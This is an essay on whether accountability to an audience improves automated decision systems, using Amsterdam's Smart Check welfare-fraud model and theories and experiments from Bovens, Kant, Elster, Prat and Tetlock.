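# Whether accountability to an audience can discipline automated decision systems

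## What it means to answer to an audience, and where an automated decision fits

Accountability is an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to an audience that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. The audience may be a court, a regulator, the press, the public or the person whom a decision affects. According to *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), elected officials in ancient Athens had to defend their conduct before a public assembly and survive a confidence vote ten times a year. People who defend such arrangements usually hope that they will inform the public and that officials will make better decisions knowing they must answer for them.

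Agencies and companies now leave some of these decisions to software. For example, a bank's program scores loan applications, and a welfare office's program selects claims to investigate. An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or that produces the scores or recommendations officials use to decide. Its deployer is the agency or company that uses it on people. Having to answer to an audience may improve the system's decisions, make them worse, or change only the reasons people receive. Distinguishing these outcomes requires some definitions.

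### Accountability as a relation

Writers on algorithms have mostly borrowed their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) wanted to establish whether European Union officials and agencies were held to account at all, and found the word too vague for that purpose. He narrowed it to a relation between an actor and an audience, which he called a "forum". The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and, especially after a failure, explain and justify it. The forum can then question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. It then passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

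Scholars dispute whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone but still gets people redress. Consequences can include a fine, a ruined career, or a veto or amendment by which the forum changes the decision itself.

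What the audience can punish matters a good deal. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) presents Bovens's definition alongside one by Staffan Lindberg, who separates the right to sanction someone for withholding an account from the right to sanction the act itself. If an audience can punish an official only for withholding an account, it gives the official a reason to explain a decision but no reason to decide differently.

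People also use "accountable" as a word of praise, which blurs its meaning. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, meaning fair and responsive behaviour, from accountability as a mechanism, meaning an arrangement under which someone can call an actor to account. Whether accountability makes officials behave better is an empirical question only in the mechanism sense, because in the virtue sense accountable officials behave well by definition.

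### A welfare score in Amsterdam

Amsterdam spent several years on a system that shows most of the parts of this relation, as journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Ordinarily a caseworker reads each application for welfare benefits and sends the doubtful ones to investigators. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over that first screening. The system, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information about the applicant, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on to investigation (Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

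A flag exposed applicants to people who could demand their bank statements, summon them to city hall and visit their homes, but it did not mean a rejection. According to a city policy adviser's figures, more than half of the investigations of applications find no wrongdoing.

The city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes what was to happen after Smart Check flagged an application. One enforcement employee would check whether the application merited investigation, another would investigate and give advice, and an employee of a different department would make the final decision. The city concludes that there is no automated decision-making. Smart Check is still an automated decision system in the sense defined above, because it produced the recommendation the officials started from. The city ran it on nearly 1,600 live applications in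 2023, and Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it that November.

Amsterdam was unusually open. Besides publishing the register entry, it gave the journalists several versions of the model and ran their tests on data that it could not legally hand over. Such openness gives an audience material to examine, but Bovens does not count it as accountability, because publication does not necessarily bring scrutiny by any particular forum. Nobody has to read the public register entry, and the entry by itself does not oblige any official to answer a reader's objection. In the city council chamber, by contrast, an alderman has to defend his policy before people who can question him and turn against him. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction for machine learning in general, arguing that transparency is necessary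 for accountability but does not amount to it.

Consultation falls short of accountability for a different reason. In 2021 the designers presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop. The designers dropped age and some other variables from the model, and the city went ahead. Bovens would class this as participation, since the Council gave its views in advance and could impose no consequences. The consultation still changed the model, so a change in a system does not by itself show that accountability produced it.

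### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Explaining a decision means describing what caused it, while justifying it means showing why it was right by some norm or standard. Smart Check's scores were easy to explain because its designers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose score a person can break down into the contribution of each feature. An official could in principle tell an applicant that her number of addresses had pushed her score over the threshold. If she then asked why people who move often should have to show the city their bank statements, the official could not answer from the breakdown.

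The choice of a fairness measure shows the gap in figures. Lighthouse Reports examined the first version of the model, before the designers tried to correct its bias, and compared applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

- Of all non-Dutch applicants, the model wrongly flagged 17.68%, against 13.70% of all Dutch applicants. By this measure the model was harder on the non-Dutch.
- Of the non-Dutch applicants whom the model flagged, 33.33% had done nothing that merited investigation, against 39.60% of the flagged Dutch applicants. By this measure a flag was less reliable for the Dutch.

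Both comparisons come from the same scores and the same threshold. Where groups actually differ in how often their applications merit investigation, narrowing one gap will generally widen another. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, reasoning that a needless investigation harms the person investigated. People can dispute that justification, but the Participation Council made the more basic objection that scoring everybody was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. More detail about how the model worked would not have answered that objection.

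Accounts differ on how explanation relates to justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification: the decision-maker says which factors led to the result and then why the result was just. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, separates the two more sharply. He argues that people expect a judge to give the facts, the legal provisions and a chain of argument that connects them, not to report the firing of her neurons or how her mind wandered during the hearing. A judge also may not simply write that an expert witness settled the matter, and Górski would hold a bank that relies on a credit score to a similar standard.

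Górski is persuasive about what a refused applicant can use. But he separates justification from explanation, and if a justification need not reflect what produced the decision, a deployer can write an excellent one for a decision that came about in some other way. Such a reason is called post hoc because it is supplied after the decision, and it may have played no part in making that decision. An audience that wants to influence decisions therefore needs the explanation as well, at least to check the justification against it.

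Accountability also requires deciding whose standards a justification must meet. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, imagines a customer who demands that a bank justify an automated refusal. Judging the answer by the bank's standards may reduce the exchange to a formality that gives the system superficial legitimacy, while judging it by the customer's lets a person with unusual views reject even the most accurate and responsible system. Binns proposes that both sides appeal to principles that all reasonable people could accept. Whichever standards are used, an audience's approval is weak evidence that a decision was right.

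### Discipline, and two routes to it

Discipline here means an improvement in the decisions themselves that comes from having to justify them. A change only in the stated reasons does not count. Suppose Amsterdam had started sending every flagged applicant a clear, courteous letter explaining the factors in the score, while the model kept flagging the same people. The letters might have been useful, for example by helping an applicant correct an error in the file, but they would not have been discipline. The test is whether, given the same applications, different people end up under investigation and the new selection is better.

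Judging whether an automated system is better requires criteria. Amsterdam's were fewer investigations, a higher share of rejections among the people investigated, no bias against vulnerable groups, and a better record than human caseworkers. Even with these plain criteria, accounts of the pilot conflict. The city reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produce fewer false alarms. Lighthouse Reports found mostly an increase in investigations, with hardly any gain in the likelihood of finding applications that merited one. It adds that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left the city without a direct comparison, although the joint article says a human reviewed each application in parallel. I put more weight on Lighthouse's reading because it had aggregate results broken down by group.

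An audience could discipline a decision-maker in two ways. One is through anticipation, when the decision-maker expects questions and decides differently as a result. Accountability in the strict sense comes after the decision, but Bovens notes that many actors foresee a forum's negative verdict and adjust their policies beforehand. Psychologists go further and study "felt accountability", which requires only that a person expects to be evaluated.

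The other route is correction, in which the audience finds fault with a decision and someone changes it, or changes how later decisions are made. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a single mother, after a neighbour who worked there secretly watched her home. She went to court and won, which corrected that one decision, but Dutch policy went on giving investigators wide powers.

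Software changes both routes, anticipation and correction. A caseworker can anticipate an appeal while reading a file. A scoring model like Smart Check gives the same inputs the same score whether or not anyone will review it, so any anticipation has to come earlier, from the people who build the system or choose to use it. When a court annuls one decision, the model stays the same. But if someone changes a feature or the threshold, the change affects every later application, for better or worse.

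The attempt to remove bias from Smart Check shows how uncertain the gain can be. The first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and the designers knew that the city would cancel the project unless they could fix this. They changed the weights of the training cases, and on the test data the gap almost disappeared. Lighthouse Reports found that the same adjustment had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. In the pilot the model was then more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Decisions clearly changed. They improved on the measure that the designers expected to have to defend, at least until the pilot, and got worse on one that nobody had asked about. (The designers may well have wanted a fair model for its own sake, so the episode cannot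 isolate the effect of an audience.)

### Three kinds of system and the people around them

In a fixed-rule system, people write every step. Amsterdam once used a Fraud Scorecard that assessed applicants by crude risk factors such as education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender. If officials assign the points for such factors by hand, an audience can ask them why they chose each one.

A statistical model trained on past cases, such as Smart Check, leaves less to individual choice. The designers pick the data, the features and the threshold, but a training procedure calculates how much each feature counts, so nobody decides how much a given number of addresses adds to the score. An audience can still ask about the choices that people did make, such as how they labelled the training data. Over half of the cases in Amsterdam's training data carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas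 caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

A language model could read the whole application and write a recommendation and a paragraph of reasons, though Amsterdam did not try this. The paragraph would look like a justification but might be entirely post hoc. Its wording could also depend on the deployer's instructions and on the model's fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), whose effects on such rationales are the subject of *Follow the Norm* (2026). Whether a machine can be an accountable party is disputed. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, objects that people too often cannot question or sanction today's AI.

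For each kind of system, three groups of people can certainly give an account: the designers, the deployer's managers, and the caseworkers who act on the output. Cooper and colleagues suggest settling four things about any such arrangement: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. For the Amsterdam score, the first three might be settled like this.

| Who | What they could have to justify | To whom |
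|---|---|---|
| Designers: the data scientists and fraud investigators who built the model | The 15 features, the training data, the fairness measure, the threshold of 0.56 | The city's managers, its data protection officer, outside experts, journalists |
| Managers: the head of the pilot and the alderman | Scoring applicants at all, continuing or stopping, the burden on people wrongly investigated | The city council, voters, the press, a court or regulator |
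| Caseworkers: enforcement and income staff | Following or overriding a flag, the steps of an investigation, the final grant or refusal | The applicant, their superiors, a court |

Dividing the work this way risks what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. The official who refuses a benefit can cite the investigation's findings and never mention the score. The designers can say that the score was only advisory. An applicant whom the investigators clear has still had her bank statements checked and perhaps her home visited, but she has no refusal to contest. The decision that mattered for her was the flag, and she will probably never meet the designers and managers, who are best placed to justify it.

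## Theories of how publicity changes reasons and decisions

Older theories about how people behave in front of an audience apply to the designers, managers and caseworkers who can answer for an automated decision. Most of these theories concern publicity, which means opening decisions, or the reasons for them, to public view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes hypothetical publicity from actual publicity. Hypothetical publicity is a thought experiment in which someone asks whether a policy would survive if its author announced it. Actual publicity means people see what officials say and decide.

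### The case for publicity

Immanuel Kant proposed the best-known thought experiment of this kind in a 1795 essay on lasting peace between states. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. Suppose a state intends to break any promise to another state whenever its survival seems to require it. If it announced this, other states would refuse to ally with it or unite against it. The policy can succeed only in secret, and Kant took this foreseeable opposition as a sign that the policy is unjust.

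An official can run this test alone before deciding, without publishing anything. But Kant admitted that passing the test doesn't show that a policy is just, only failing it shows that a policy is unjust. A ruler with irresistible power can announce that he will execute the leaders of any rebellion, because the announcement does not weaken him. A welfare office is in a similar position on a smaller scale, because people who need benefits have to apply however harsh its published rules are.

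Some policies also need secrecy for harmless reasons. A tax office that published exactly which returns it would audit would mainly help evaders. A defender of Kant can reply that the office could still announce its general policy of auditing by an undisclosed rule. That reply preserves the test but weakens it, because people can't judge much about the rule's fairness from the general policy alone.

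Jeremy Bentham, the English jurist and philosopher, was concerned with actual exposure. In *On Publicity*, he wrote that "secrecy is an instrument of conspiracy" and so should not be the system of a regular government. (The wording may not be quite his, because the essay belongs to his *Political Tactics*, whose English text, according to *Utility and Democracy*, is a retranslation of a French version of his manuscripts.) He gave the job of watching officials to what he called the Public Opinion Tribunal, the members of the community acting as judges of their rulers. They cannot command or coerce officials, only influence them. Bentham compared this to the way young children influence their parents without having any authority over them.

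Bentham's argument for publicity is strongest in cases of abuse. An official who takes bribes or favours friends knows the public would condemn what he is doing, and exposure gives him a reason to stop. It is less clear what publicity does for an honest official who is unsure which decision is right. She has no misconduct to stop, and she may not know what the public would think of either choice.

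### The civilizing force of hypocrisy

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, asked what happens when selfish people have to argue in public. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), he observed that some theories treat politics as private acts, above all the secret vote, that produce a compromise between fixed interests. Unlike a voter in a booth, who does not have to give anyone a reason, a speaker in an assembly has to persuade people who do not share his interests, and telling them that a proposal would be good for him will not do so.

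Damele, in *Argumentation, negotiation and persuasion in constitution-making processes*, quotes Elster's claim that even "purely self-interested" actors may be "forced or induced" to adopt the language of impartial argument. In an article on the strategic uses of argument, Elster describes a self-interested speaker as hiding his interest behind an impartial equivalent, meaning a principle that also recommends what he wants.

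Publicity may change the decision as well as the stated reasons, because a speaker who has defended a principle in public has to stand by it when it stops suiting him or look like an opportunist. Listeners also distrust a principle that matches the speaker's interest exactly, so a shrewd speaker may pick one that goes partly against his interest. Some speakers may eventually come to believe what they at first only pretended to believe. Elster calls all of this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy".

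Suppose the manager of a benefits office wants a scoring system mainly to save on salaries, but publicly defends it by saying that it treats similar cases alike. A journalist later finds two nearly identical applicants with very different scores. The manager now has to fix the discrepancy or give up that defense. If he fixes it well, the system's decisions improve even though his motive hasn't changed.

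However, there is usually more than one respectable principle to choose from. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, found that large parties tend to want majority voting and defend it by the country's need for stable government, while small parties tend to want proportional elections and appeal to broad representation. Large and small states even appeal to the same value, equality, though the large ones mean equality between voters and the small ones equality between states. In these cases, having to argue impartially changed what people said, but their positions still followed their interests. Our manager may likewise avoid changing his decisions if he can switch his justification from "like cases alike" to "value for the taxpayer" without anyone objecting.

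Appeals to the public good can still be sincere. Elster points out that nobody would gain by invoking the public interest if nobody were ever moved by it. But an observer has to tell sincere arguments from disguised ones, and Seidman (2009), in *Comments on Elster*, asks whether the underlying distinction between interest, passion and reason can be maintained. These difficulties matter less for judging decisions, because one can check whether a principle constrained what an official did without knowing whether he believed in it.

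Mansbridge, in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, argues that self-interest has a legitimate role in deliberation because questions of common concern often have winners and losers. A claimant who objects that a home visit would humiliate her gives the office information it needs. If she feels obliged to restate her objection as a general principle, some of that information may be lost.

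### Playing to the crowd

Elster himself thought that publicity had serious drawbacks. He compared the Philadelphia convention of 1787, which wrote the American constitution in secret, with the French assembly of 1789 to 1791, which debated in public. The Philadelphia records show some very hard bargaining and some exceptionally good discussion. In the French records, speakers argue entirely in terms of the public interest, but other evidence shows that many spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear. Radical delegates insisted on roll-call votes so that lists of their opponents could circulate in Paris. Elster thinks this fear contributed a good deal to the defeat of proposals for a second chamber and an absolute royal veto.

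Publicity therefore changed decisions in Paris, though hardly by improving anyone's reasoning. The two assemblies also differed in much more than their openness, so the comparison is more useful as an illustration of the theory than as a test of it. Studies of institutions that changed their own rules test it better.

James Madison, who attended the Philadelphia convention, justified its secrecy by saying that members who had committed themselves publicly at the start would have felt that consistency required them to hold their ground. In secret, a member could drop an opinion as soon as he stopped believing it. The argument about hypocrisy relies on this pressure for consistency to hold a hypocrite to a good principle, but it can also hold an honest person to a mistake. This is one route to defensive bolstering, which means defending a position already taken instead of re-examining it. A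 manager who has publicly promised that his scoring system is fair may respond to the journalist's two applicants by looking for differences between them.

People expect publicity to make speakers give reasons that stand up to questioning and appeal to interests the public shares. The political theorist Simone Chambers separates these two benefits to explain the costs of publicity. Behind closed doors, participants can question one another closely, but they may settle on reasons that serve only the people in the room. In front of a mass audience, speakers do appeal to the public, but often through what Chambers calls plebiscitary reason, relying on flattery, slogans or shared prejudice because nobody can press them with follow-up questions.

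An alderman can win applause at a rally by saying that a new system catches cheats, but a small committee with the figures in front of it would ask how many innocent people the system sends to investigators. On this view, the effect of publicity depends largely on whether the audience can question the speaker and understand the answers, which a large audience may be less able to do. Poor public reasoning does not always mean a poor decision, since the alderman may have studied the error rates carefully and left them out of his speech. A poor decision is more likely when he chooses the system because it will make a good speech.

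Public justification poses a different problem for experts because laypeople often cannot follow their reasons. An experienced caseworker may be right to distrust a document without being able to say what is wrong with it. If she has to defend every decision to outsiders, she may act only on grounds that she can put into words. That would stop her from acting on a prejudice she could not defend, but also from using some of her skill.

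### The wrong kind of transparency

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, by the economist Andrea Prat (2005), raises a similar worry using a model without speeches. In the model, an official privately sees some evidence and chooses between two options. She is neither lazy nor corrupt, but she wants the audience to think her able, perhaps because it decides whether she keeps her job. Earlier work by the economist Bengt Holmström had shown that more information about a worker never does harm when the problem is to get that person to work hard and pay can depend on what the employer observes. Prat shows that more information can do harm when the official has evidence of her own and is motivated by reputation. The crucial distinction is between seeing what she chose and seeing how the choice turned out.

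In a hypothetical example, a program recommends paying certain benefit claims without investigation. A caseworker can accept the recommendation (option A) or override it and send the claim to investigators (option B). Accepting is right 80% of the time. Half of the caseworkers always identify the right option from the file, and the other half do so 70% of the time. None of them knows which kind she is. In 1,000 decisions, split evenly between the two kinds, their readings of the files would be as follows.

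| | Evidence points to A | Evidence points to B | Correct if they follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers who always see the truth | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Caseworkers who see it 70% of the time | 310 | 190 | 350 |
| All | 710 | 290 | 850 |

If everyone follows the evidence, 85% of the decisions are correct, which beats accepting every recommendation.

Now suppose the audience sees only whether a caseworker accepted or overrode the program. The better caseworkers made 400 of the 710 acceptances, so the audience would give someone who accepts a 0.56 chance of being one of them. They made only 100 of the 290 overrides, so the chance for someone who overrides is about 0.34. Overriding looks bad because the weaker caseworkers' mistakes lead them to see grounds for it almost twice as often as the better ones do.

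A caseworker whose evidence points to B ought to override, because B is right in 170 of those 290 cases, or about 59%. But overriding would lower her reputation and accepting would raise it, so she accepts. Every other caseworker reasons the same way, so everyone chooses A and accuracy falls to 80%. This outcome also requires the audience to keep thinking poorly of anyone who overrides, even when nobody does. Because all caseworkers now behave alike, the audience also learns nothing about which of them are able.

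If the audience also learns which option was right, following the evidence again gives a caseworker the better expected reputation. A correct decision then implies a 0.59 chance that she is one of the better kind, since they make 500 of the 850 correct decisions. A wrong one rules this out, because the better kind never err. When her evidence points to B, she expects a reputation of about 0.34 from overriding and 0.24 from accepting, so she overrides, and accuracy returns to 85%.

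With these numbers, the audience needs to learn the truth in only about 68% of cases, provided that the caseworker cannot tell in advance which ones. But if investigators discover the truth about every claim that a caseworker sends them and nobody checks the claims that the office pays, the caseworker does best by accepting. Accepting still earns her 0.56 because nobody can show that she was wrong. An office that wanted its caseworkers to use their judgement would have to check some of the paid claims as well.

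Knowing the outcome is not always a cure, as Prat's own example shows. Put into terms of fraud work, half of the claims that reach a group of investigators are fraudulent. Able investigators, who make up half the group, always recognise a fraudulent claim but can only guess about an honest one, and the others guess about everything. If the audience expects them to report what they see, it will form these estimates of an investigator's chance of being able:

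- After a verdict of "fraud", 2/3 if the verdict was right and 1/2 if it was wrong.
- After a verdict of "honest", 1/2 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong.

If the claim turns out to be fraudulent, investigators look better for having said "fraud", and if it turns out to be honest, they look equally good either way. An investigator who thinks a claim looks honest could still be mistaken, so "fraud" is the safer verdict for her too. Nobody has a reason to report that a claim looks honest, and accuracy drops from 62.5% to 50%. If the audience saw only whether each verdict was right, and not the verdict itself, investigators would again do best by following the evidence. Prat finds that, in general, revealing an official's choice does harm when one reading of the evidence suggests much greater ability than the other.

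After a decision, the audience would always gain from looking at the choice, because doing so helps it identify able officials. In cases like this one, though, it would do better to promise beforehand not to look. Prat connects this to rules that keep deliberations confidential while a decision is under way, and reports that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, does not let its citizens demand information about a public decision until the government has implemented it.

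However, hiding choices would be a drastic remedy in public administration, because a claimant cannot contest a decision she does not know about, and officials who take bribes, whom Prat's model leaves out, would welcome the secrecy. The more useful lesson from the model is that an audience can safely allow more openness about choices when it is more likely to see their consequences. Consequences are hardest to see when they come late, as with a health reform whose provisions everyone can read years before anyone can judge its effects.

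Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency* identifies a limit even to publishing outcomes. An official judged by results may choose whatever is most likely to prove correct, which is the wrong policy when one mistake does much more harm than the other. Suppose a social worker thinks there is a 30% chance that a child is in danger. She should probably visit, but if her reputation depends on how often her predictions come true, she has a reason to stay away.

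### What each theory assumes about the decision-maker

These theories make different predictions partly because they assume different kinds of decision-makers. The table lists what a decision-maker must be able to foresee, whether she must care about her reputation, and what she must know about her audience for each mechanism to work.

| Theory | Foresight | Care for reputation | Knowledge of the audience |
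|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's test | How people would react if she announced the policy | None | Only what anyone would have reason to oppose |
| Bentham's tribunal | That abuse may come to light | Fear of public condemnation | What the public condemns |
| Elster's hypocrisy | That others will notice inconsistency | Dislike of looking selfish or opportunistic | Which principles listeners accept as impartial |
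| Chambers's crowd-pleasing | Which words will win applause | Desire for popularity | What the crowd already likes or fears |
| Prat's conformism | What the audience will infer from each choice | Desire to look able, and nothing else | What it expects of an able official, and what it will find out |

An official who does not share Kant's concern for justice may foresee that everyone would oppose her policy and decide to keep it secret for that reason. His test therefore disciplines only people who are willing to abide by its result, whereas the other mechanisms can affect people with no such scruples.

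Hypocrisy can also fail to have a civilizing effect when a decision-maker foresees the cases that would test his stated principle. The manager who defended his system by saying it treats like cases alike got into trouble because he had not anticipated the journalist's two applicants. With better foresight, he would have chosen a vaguer principle. Publicity is more likely to change his decisions if the audience can raise cases he did not think of and remembers what he said last time.

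Prat's assumptions about knowledge are the most demanding. The official must know what the audience believes about the two options and work out how it will interpret each of them, but she need not know what it would like her to choose. In that respect his conformism differs from conformity to the audience, which means adopting the view one believes the audience already holds. Prat attributes to the economist Canice Prendergast a model of that behaviour, in which an employee slants a report towards what he thinks his employer has already concluded. An employer can discourage such slanting by keeping her opinion to herself, but this would not help the caseworkers in the example, who accept the program's recommendation because everyone knows that it is usually right.

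## Controlled experiments on people who expect to justify their decisions

Elster's speaker and Prat's caseworker both act differently because they foresee an audience's reaction, but the speaker may decide better as a result, while the caseworker decides worse. Observing real offices rarely shows which effect is more common, because officials under close scrutiny usually differ from other officials in many other ways. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people to groups at random. They tell one group that it will have to justify its judgements to somebody and promise another group anonymity. Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, began the best-known series of these experiments in the early 1980s.

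Tetlock's experiments test only part of accountability as Bovens defines it. The participants were typically students, and the audience might be a stranger they expected to talk to briefly. The stranger could form a low opinion of them but could not fine them or end their careers. Tetlock varied how accountable participants felt, so his results concern the discipline that comes from expecting to be judged, not from being corrected afterward.

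### Three responses to an audience

In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock had people take positions that they expected to justify to someone else. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his early work, those who knew that this person was liberal or conservative shifted their stated positions towards the person's views without thinking in more complex ways. Those who did not know the person's views kept their positions but thought about the matter in more complex ways.

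Another experiment from the same year concerned a murder trial. People who read evidence piece by piece tend to give too much weight to what they read first, which psychologists call a primacy effect. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) reports that participants who expected to justify their judgement remembered the evidence better and showed no primacy effect, but only if they knew about the audience before they saw the evidence. People who learn of the audience afterwards can choose their words more carefully, but they have already read the evidence with their first impression in mind.

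In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) combined the two ideas in a larger experiment. They asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some participants believed that their answers were anonymous. The others expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of them knew that this partner was consistently liberal, some knew that the partner was consistently conservative, and the rest knew nothing about the partner's views.

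The experimenters also varied the order of the tasks. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue for five minutes, which the experimenters promised to keep confidential, and then marked their attitudes on scales that their partner would see. The other half marked the scales first. Everyone who had an audience knew about it from the start, so the order determined only whether people had committed themselves before they wrote down their thoughts.

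Two coders then scored the written thoughts for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote that killing is always wrong, whatever the crime, would score 1. Someone torn between disgust at a crime and fear of executing an innocent person would score 3, and someone who worked out when each concern should prevail would score 5. The score measures how a person puts an argument together, so a supporter and an opponent of the death penalty can score equally well.

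The table gives the average scores. Attitudes also run from 1 to 7, with higher numbers more liberal.

| Expected audience | Complexity (thoughts first) | Attitude (thoughts first) | Complexity (attitude first) | Attitude (attitude first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 4.80 | 1.64 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 4.68 | 1.39 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 5.49 | 1.32 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 4.37 | 1.47 | 4.67 |

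Participants who wrote their thoughts first and knew their partner's politics conformed to them. Their views moved from 4.80 to 5.49 with a liberal partner and to 4.37 with a conservative one. People who did not know their partner's views had no position to conform to. They thought through the objections that someone might raise, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism, and the complexity of their thoughts rose from 1.56 to 2.05.

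Participants who had already marked their attitudes did nearly the opposite. If they expected an audience, their thoughts became simpler and more one-sided than those of the anonymous group, because they were collecting reasons why they were right. This is defensive bolstering, which Madison had feared from delegates who committed themselves in public. Without an audience, taking a position did not narrow people's thinking, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected it to do so a little. The anonymous participants scored about the same whether they gave their attitudes or their thoughts first, so the narrowing required both a commitment and an audience.

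The results on conformity also differed from what Tetlock and colleagues had expected. Participants moved towards their partner's view only if they had time to write down their thoughts first, and their confidential notes leaned the same way. Those who expected a liberal partner listed more liberal thoughts and fewer conservative ones than the anonymous group. The researchers had assumed that people adopt the audience's view to avoid the effort of thinking, in which case the order of the tasks should not have mattered. They conclude that participants tried to see the issue as their partner would and partly adopted that view. But participants who were only rehearsing for the conversation might have written the same notes.

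An audience may change what people say without changing what they decide. In an interview with the journalist Julie Beck, Tetlock described "elastic-band" shifts, in which people move toward the audience's views and return to their own once it has gone (Beck, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*). A caseworker whose opinions shift this way may satisfy her supervisor at a review meeting and then go on deciding files as before.

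The gain from self-criticism was also small in absolute terms. A score of 2.05 is about halfway between seeing one side of an issue and seeing two, and no participant reached 7. Because capital punishment and nuclear policy have no agreed right answer, the experiment could not show that people who thought in more complex ways reached better conclusions.

### When more thought improves a judgement

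Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test and had them predict those people's other answers, so the predictions could be checked. Participants who learned before reading the responses that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate, and more realistic about how often they would be right, than those who learned it afterwards or had no audience. The improvement went along with more complex thinking, which supports Tetlock's explanation of it.

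Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, studied 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers in Israel. They proposed that people stop considering alternatives too early when they are short of time, and keep considering them for longer when they worry about how others will evaluate their judgement. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite these experiments as evidence that accountability makes people take evidence against their own hypothesis more seriously. An official in a busy welfare office may face both pressures, expecting an appeal but having only a few minutes for each file.

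Accountability can also restrain people's flattering opinions of themselves. Sedikides and Herbst (2002) found in *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?* that it does so by turning people's attention to their weaknesses. This resembles pre-emptive self-criticism, except that people examine their own abilities instead of a political issue.

### When more thought makes it worse

Tetlock and Boettger suspected that the same effort would do harm when most of the information was irrelevant. They gave 160 undergraduates descriptions of a student called Robert and asked them to predict his grades. Some participants learned only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also learned that he played tennis a few times a month, that he described himself as cheerful, and that he had never dated one person for longer than two months. In a second task, they asked how likely it was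 that a psychotherapy patient was abusing a child, and some descriptions again included irrelevant details, such as that the patient liked to tell jokes.

Earlier experiments had shown that irrelevant details make people's predictions less extreme, as if knowing that a student plays tennis made his study habits less informative. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. Tetlock and Boettger found that the effect was stronger among participants who expected to justify their predictions than among those who did not.

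Tetlock and Boettger included other groups to test whether accountable people simply avoid extreme predictions because those are harder to defend. When the additional details were relevant, for example that Robert found his courses extremely interesting, accountable participants responded to them more strongly than the others did. They were using more of whatever information they had, relevant or not, and had not become better at telling the difference.

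One could also object that participants reasonably assumed an experimenter would not mention tennis unless it mattered. Tetlock and Boettger tried to prevent this by telling participants that they might not find the information useful and could predict an average grade. They also kept only irrelevant details that at least 80% of a separate group of students judged to have no predictive value. These precautions weaken the objection but do not fully remove it, because someone preparing to face an audience may still wonder whether she will be asked why she ignored half of the description.

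Suppose a caseworker's file contains two items that predict fraud and thirty that do not. If she has to justify her decision, she may discuss all thirty-two. Her written reasons would look more thorough, but her decision might be less accurate.

Irrelevant information is not the only source of trouble. Tetlock and Mellers list experiments in which accountability made people:

- put more resources into a failing course of action because they had already spent so much on it;
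- fall for reasoning that sounded plausible but was wrong;
- avoid risk and uncertainty without much regard to whether it was worth avoiding.

A 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, which Tetlock and colleagues describe, shows how the first of these can happen. Decision-makers were most likely to increase their investment in a failing policy when they had little job security and had to answer to a sceptical board of directors. The board presumably wanted them to admit mistakes early, but its scepticism made admitting them riskier. A manager whose scoring system is performing badly may be in the same position when answering to a hostile council.

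### The conditions under which accountability helps

By the late 1990s there were enough of these findings to look for a pattern. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and asked when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. They concluded that people are most likely to think hard and self-critically if they learn before making up their minds that they will have to answer to an audience

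- whose views they do not know,
- that is interested in accuracy,
- that is interested in how they reach their judgement,
- that is reasonably well informed, and
- that has a legitimate reason to ask.

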